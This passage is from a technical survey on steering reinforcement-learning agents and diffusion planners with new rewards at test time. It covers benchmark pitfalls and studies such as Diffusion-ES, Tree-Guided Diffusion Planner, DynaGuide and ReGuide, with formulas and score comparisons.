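Tu and colleagues compared five kinds of features, including those of FB and HILP. On a large ant maze, FB with least squares succeeded in 52.4% of trials. Park and colleagues had reported 0% for FB on large ant mazes with different data. The gap does not measure progress, because the two studies used different benchmarks, but it shows that a method's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another.

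### What an average can hide

FB's 81% in the study by Touati and colleagues is an average over tasks and datasets, and some individual changes of reward fared much worse. The cheetah's walking reward rises with its speed up to 2 meters per second, and its running reward rises up to 10. At any speed, the running reward is therefore at least a fifth of the walking reward. With the APS data, FB scored 844 for walking, so the same policy would have earned at least 169 under the running reward. When asked to run, FB scored 267, while the agent with inverse-curiosity features scored 432. Treating the switch from walking to running as an edit, the fraction followed is at most

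$$\frac{267-169}{432-169} = 0.37$$

It could be lower, because the best possible runner may earn more than 432.

A percentage of a specialist's score doesn't subtract what the agent would have earned without the edit. Suppose a specialist earns 900 on a new reward, the edited agent 720 and the unedited agent 700. The benchmark score is 80%, but the fraction followed is only 0.1, because the edit gained 20 of a possible 200 points. This matters most when test tasks overlap, as standing and walking do, because walking already earns much of the reward for standing upright.

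A method's score can also look good because the specialist it is compared with did poorly. Touati and colleagues point out that offline TD3 did so poorly on the quadruped with the Proto data that dividing by its score ranked one of the other methods artificially high. Park and colleagues summarize their results with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of scores. This is a reasonable way to rank methods when results vary widely, but it discards the lowest 64 of HILP's 256 results, which may include those for the rewards it failed to follow.

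In another test, Touati and colleagues took an agent that had learned only to reach goals and gave it other rewards by treating them as mixtures of goals. With the RND data, it averaged 41% of the specialist's score, but results varied widely by environment, from 84% in the maze and 62% on the quadruped to 17% on the walker and 2% on the cheetah.

A benchmark average is most informative about new rewards that resemble the ones in the benchmark. The test tasks for the bodies were mainly ordinary movements such as standing, walking and running, and none required an agent to keep an old goal while avoiding one new region. An engineer planning such an edit would learn more from running it once and comparing the result with the unedited agent's behavior than from seeing the average rise by a few points.

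## Diffusion planners steered by a new reward

A zero-shot agent turns a new reward into a task vector that selects a policy. A diffusion planner instead learns to generate whole trajectories like those in a set of recordings, and a reward chosen at test time makes high-reward trajectories more likely. Many of these planners have no value head, so no value estimates from the old reward remain after an edit. But if the recordings rarely show the behavior that the new reward favors, the planner will rarely generate it.

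### Generating a trajectory by removing noise

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, describe the usual design. A trajectory τ is a grid of numbers with one column per time step, which holds the state and the action at that step. Training mixes each recorded trajectory τ⁰ with random noise ε:

$$\tau^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

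As the noise level k rises, ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A neural network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy trajectory. To plan, the agent starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean trajectory remains. The planner in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the first state fixed at the agent's current state.

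A diffusion planner generates all the steps of a trajectory at once, so its search depth is the length of the trajectory. It doesn't need a world model to predict each state from the one before, but the planned states are not guaranteed to follow from the actions. Zhang and Guo therefore add a training loss that penalizes transitions inconsistent with a separately learned model.

### How much reward a rare trajectory needs

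Let p(τ) be the learned distribution and R(τ) the total new reward of a trajectory. The planner then aims to sample from

$$p^*(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β gives the reward more influence. LOOP weights its candidate plans by the same rule, so a rarer trajectory again needs a higher reward to draw level. If it is 1,000 times rarer than its rival, the two become equally likely when its reward is higher by β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. A trajectory 10 times rarer needs an advantage of 2.3β, and one a million times rarer needs 13.8β. A trajectory with zero probability stays impossible whatever its reward. Unlike the policy prior in tree search, which loses influence as simulations accumulate, p keeps the same weight for as long as β stays the same.

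In the corridor with the swapped goals, suppose the recordings contain 1,000 walks to the left for every walk to the right. Under the new reward, walking right earns a discounted 0.478 and walking left earns nothing. The planner walks right 11% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 0.05. The fraction followed is almost equal to these percentages because the unedited planner hardly ever earns the new reward.

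The old reward used in training can also make a trajectory less likely under p. Zhang and Guo weight each training recording by the total reward it earned, so a recording that earned a tenth as much as another counts a tenth as much. If the network fits the weighted data exactly, the new reward must be an additional 2.3β higher for the lower-earning trajectory to offset this. Their training also includes a loss that favors trajectories with high predicted reward. Replacing the reward at test time would not remove the old reward's effect on p.

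### Following a gradient or selecting samples

One way to approximate p* is to adjust every denoising step. The planner needs the direction in which a noisy trajectory becomes more likely under p*, which is

$$\nabla \log p^*(\tau^k) = \nabla \log p(\tau^k) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{R(\tau^0)/\beta}\mid \tau^k\right]$$

The noise network supplies the gradient of log p. The expectation covers every clean trajectory that could lie behind the noisy one, which is too many to evaluate. *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026) replaces them all with a single estimate of the clean trajectory:

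$$\hat\tau^0 = \frac{\tau^k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

Here ε_θ is the predicted noise. The reward's contribution then becomes ∇R(τ̂⁰)/β, which the planner can compute if R is differentiable. *ChronoForest* (2026) likewise applies its guidance to the estimated clean trajectory when planning in mazes.

This shortcut can miss a rare alternative. At high noise levels, the estimate is close to the average recording, which in the corridor ends almost exactly at the left goal. A reward of 1 at the right goal and 0 elsewhere has zero gradient at that endpoint, whereas the full expectation would include the rare walks to the right. A reward that rises steadily with closeness to the right goal avoids this problem. The gradient-based tests below all use rewards that change smoothly with distance or error.

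The planner can instead draw N complete trajectories, score them and keep the best. This works with any reward, but it can make a trajectory at most N times as likely as before. If the desired behavior appears once in 1,000 samples, a planner that draws 128 samples per decision will draw it in 12% of decisions. It would need about 690 samples for an even chance of drawing it at least once.

### Diffusion-ES and driving on request

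*Diffusion-ES* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of selection in driving. Its diffusion model learned eight-second vehicle paths from nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs. The planner draws 128 paths, scores them and resamples them so that high-scoring paths appear more often. It adds a little noise to each path and denoises it again, which produces variants that still look like recorded driving. After 20 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring path.

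The reward function simulates each path using a simple model of the car, with other vehicles moving at constant velocity. It scores the path on safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and is not differentiable. In ordinary driving, Diffusion-ES scored 92, the same as PDM-Closed, a planner designed for this benchmark. A rule-based driver scored 77, and three learned policies that did no planning scored between 50 and 72.

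The recordings already contain this kind of driving, so the score is weak evidence of how well the planner follows unusual rewards. Even when Yang and colleagues cut the search to 32 paths, ten denoising steps and two rounds, the score fell only to 91.

In each of eight further tasks, a language model turned a written instruction, such as one to weave through several lanes of dense traffic, into code that altered the driving reward, for instance by adding a bonus for getting closer to a lane. All planners received the same altered reward, and Yang and colleagues averaged success over ten random seeds. Diffusion-ES did best overall. A version of PDM-Closed that could change lanes did worse than Diffusion-ES on four of the eight tasks. The original PDM-Closed only proposes paths along its current lane, so it is a weak comparison for these maneuvers.

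For most of the tasks, nuPlan contains no example of the requested maneuver. The parts of the maneuver are probably less unusual, because the model generates only eight seconds at a time, without the surrounding traffic as an input. The shape of a lane change may be common among the recorded paths even if nobody in the recordings weaves through dense traffic. When Yang and colleagues gave the model the scene as an input, it became much harder to steer, because fewer paths were likely in that scene. In the formula for p*, the same path had a smaller p and so needed more reward.

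Yang and colleagues also compared selection with gradient guidance, using a differentiable reward for staying in a lane at a target speed. Diffusion-ES had an average lane error of 0.61, compared with 1.22 for gradient guidance and at least 2.34 for two sampling planners without a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reward's gradient is a poor guide for noisy trajectories. The comparison does not show how well guidance through an estimated clean trajectory would have done.

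### Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner and misleading rewards

Gradients can also lead a planner to the wrong peak when a reward has several. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (TDP; Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) addresses this in two stages. It first generates a varied batch of trajectories by pushing them apart in features that the reward does not depend on, such as a robot's joint angles. It then cuts each trajectory at a random point, adds noise to the part after the cut and denoises that part again using the reward's gradient. The planner keeps the trajectory with the highest score.

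The tests cover three environments. In a maze, the agent has to touch a piece of gold that lies off the shortest path before reaching its goal. A simulated arm has to stack blocks, place each at a given target, or choose between a broad region of moderate reward and a narrow region of higher reward. A four-legged ant has to visit four goals in order of priority. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. Diffuser is an earlier planner that generates one trajectory with gradient guidance, and AdaptDiffuser is a version of it trained further on artificial demonstrations.

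| Task | Diffuser | Best of several guided samples | AdaptDiffuser | TDP, first stage only | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, single-task | 6.8 | 21.1 | – | 24.7 | 43.7 |
| Maze, multi-task | 8.8 | 44.9 | – | 47.2 | 72.4 |
| Arm, stack | 51.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Arm, place | 21.3 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 36.9 |
| Arm, choose where to place | 31.1 | 35.7 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 66.8 |
| Ant, goals found | 1.5 | 61.3 | – | 65.8 | 66.1 |

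TDP's advantage is largest where the reward is misleading. When the arm chooses where to place blocks, each block earns a full point in the narrow region and half a point in the broad one. Putting every block in the broad region would score 50%, so TDP must have put at least a third of its blocks in the narrow region. Nearly all of this gain came from the second stage, since the planner still scored 66.6% without the force that pushes trajectories apart.

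The new tasks mostly require new combinations of movements from the planners' training data. The arm's planner was trained on block-stacking demonstrations, and the maze planner on trajectories from a start to an end with no required stop on the way. Jeon and colleagues also prove that, for an idealized reward with two peaks, guidance from pure noise can end at a peak outside the data, while guidance from a lightly noised sample reaches the best peak. The proof assumes that the best trajectory lies within the space the data cover. If an edit to the reward moves it outside that space, starting from a lightly noised sample loses this advantage.

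### DynaGuide and goals given as pictures

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, steer a robot policy that uses diffusion to generate 16 actions at a time. The policy learned only to imitate demonstrations. A separate dynamics model predicts the outcome of the proposed actions as a vector of image features, and the user supplies pictures of desired and undesired outcomes. The new reward is

$$d = \log\sum_i e^{-D_i^{+}/\sigma} \;-\; \log\sum_j e^{-D_j^{-}/\sigma}$$

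where D⁺ and D⁻ are the squared distances from the predicted outcome to the desired and undesired pictures, and σ sets how sharply the closest pictures dominate. Matching one desired picture is enough for a high score. Simply adding up the distances did not work, because pictures of an open drawer and a pressed button would then pull the robot toward both at once. In practice, plain distances worked better than squared ones.

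In CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, DynaGuide produced the requested behavior in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as the unguided policy. The unguided rate was therefore about 8%. If perfect success is possible, the fraction followed is

$$\frac{0.70-0.08}{1-0.08} \approx 0.67$$

This measurement is unusually direct because the policy's weights stayed the same. But the policy already performed all these behaviors and chose among them fairly evenly, so there was no strong existing preference for the new reward to override. A policy trained to take an image of the goal as input was nearly perfect on the same tasks.

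That goal-conditioned policy failed when the pictures became less specific. For these underspecified objectives, Du and Song set the drawer or switch to the desired position but placed the robot and all other objects at random. The goal-conditioned policy then succeeded less than 10% of the time on average. DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often, so its success rate was probably no higher than about 54%. Du and Song explain that each picture is a noisy description of the goal, but DynaGuide combines 20 of them, which cancels some of the noise. The goal-conditioned policy received a single picture unlike those it had trained on.

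They also tested a rare behavior by removing 99% of the demonstrations of turning on the switch. They removed these only from the policy's training data, so the dynamics model could still predict the result of turning on the switch. Guidance still succeeded in 40% of trials and did better than sampling five action sequences per decision and picking the best with the same dynamics model. If 1% of sequences led to the switch, a sample of five would include one in only about 5% of decisions, so a larger sample might have narrowed the gap.

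Du and Song also tested guidance on a real robot arm, using a policy trained only to move cups and a new goal of reaching for a computer mouse. Guidance doubled the number of attempts to grasp the mouse, but the arm still reached for the cup more often. They counted attempts rather than successful grasps because they did not expect the policy to pick the mouse up. Here, too, the dynamics model was trained on data that the policy was not, including over 3,600 recordings of people moving computer mice.

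### ReGuide and the limits of a dynamics model

Guidance through a dynamics model depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, so *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) applies it only when the robot has drifted away from its demonstrations but can still recover. The method divides each task into phases and measures how far the predicted next state is from typical states of the current phase. It applies no guidance when this distance is below a lower threshold, because guidance could spoil a correct action, or above an upper threshold, where the dynamics model has to extrapolate and its gradient may point in a bad direction.

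On the Transport task, the unguided policy succeeded in 46.6% of trials. Guidance with only the lower threshold added 1.4 percentage points, and adding the upper threshold raised the gain to 4.4 points. The larger gain is about two standard errors, so the evidence for the upper threshold is moderate. In a separate test on the same task, the policy succeeded in 51.4% of trials when guided through the estimated clean actions and in 48.9% when guided through the noisy ones. Lin and colleagues trained their dynamics model on clean actions, which may explain the difference. Du and Song had added noise to their model's training data, and guidance worked much worse without that noise.

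ReGuide's guidance pulls the robot back toward the demonstrations, which contain the desired behavior by design, so ReGuide does not test a new reward. A reward edit often requires behavior that the demonstrations lack. If that behavior lies far from every demonstrated state, the upper threshold would switch off guidance just when the robot needs it. Relaxing the threshold would help only if the dynamics model had learned from data that cover the new behavior.

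### Stronger guidance or better sampling

If a planner stays too close to its recordings, an engineer can strengthen the guidance, which amounts to lowering β. In theory this makes any possible trajectory reachable, but a strong gradient pushes the noisy trajectory into regions where the noise network was never trained, and its prediction errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Du and Song saw success rise with guidance strength until the actions became unstable. When Jeon and colleagues raised the strength from 50 to 200, TDP's score for choosing where to place blocks fell from 68.2 to 64.0.

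Du and Song repeated each denoising step four times, which let them use stronger guidance because the noise network had more chances to correct the trajectory. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, adding the same technique to the best-of-several method raised the score for placing blocks from 31.4 to 35.5 but lowered the score for stacking them from 59.9 to 56.8. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a related problem in image generation, where a process that follows the reward's gradient does not reach equilibrium before generation ends.

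Drawing more samples avoids excessive guidance but helps only if some of the samples are good. In the ant's maze, increasing the number of samples from 32 to 256 helped the best-of-several method find more goals and raised its score from 53.5 to 69.3, nearly level with TDP's 69.5. In the block-placement task, increasing the number from 6 to 24 raised its score only from 34.8 to 37.2, while TDP scored 65.1 with six. Many of the extra samples probably ended in the same broad region because the same gradient guided them all.

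Repeated selection can find behaviors that a single large draw would probably miss. Suppose a new behavior needs two unusual changes, each with a chance of 1 in 100. A single draw of 128 trajectories has only about a 1% chance of including one with both changes, but a 72% chance of including one with the first. If that change alone raises the reward, a planner like Diffusion-ES keeps it and searches for the second in a later round. If only both changes together raise the reward, selection doesn't favor trajectories with just one, and repeated selection loses its advantage. The driving rewards written from language could include bonuses for individual changes.

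When neither approach is enough, the engineer can change the training data. Lin and colleagues added successful guided trials and retrained the policy, which raised success on Transport from 46.6% to 70.6%, compared with 51.4% for guidance alone. On a task where the arm moves a can, retraining with guided trials gave 67.6% success, compared with 57.6% for retraining with the same number of successful unguided trials. With a new reward, the same procedure could make rare behavior common enough for guidance to find, provided that some early trials succeed, but the agent would then need further training after the edit.
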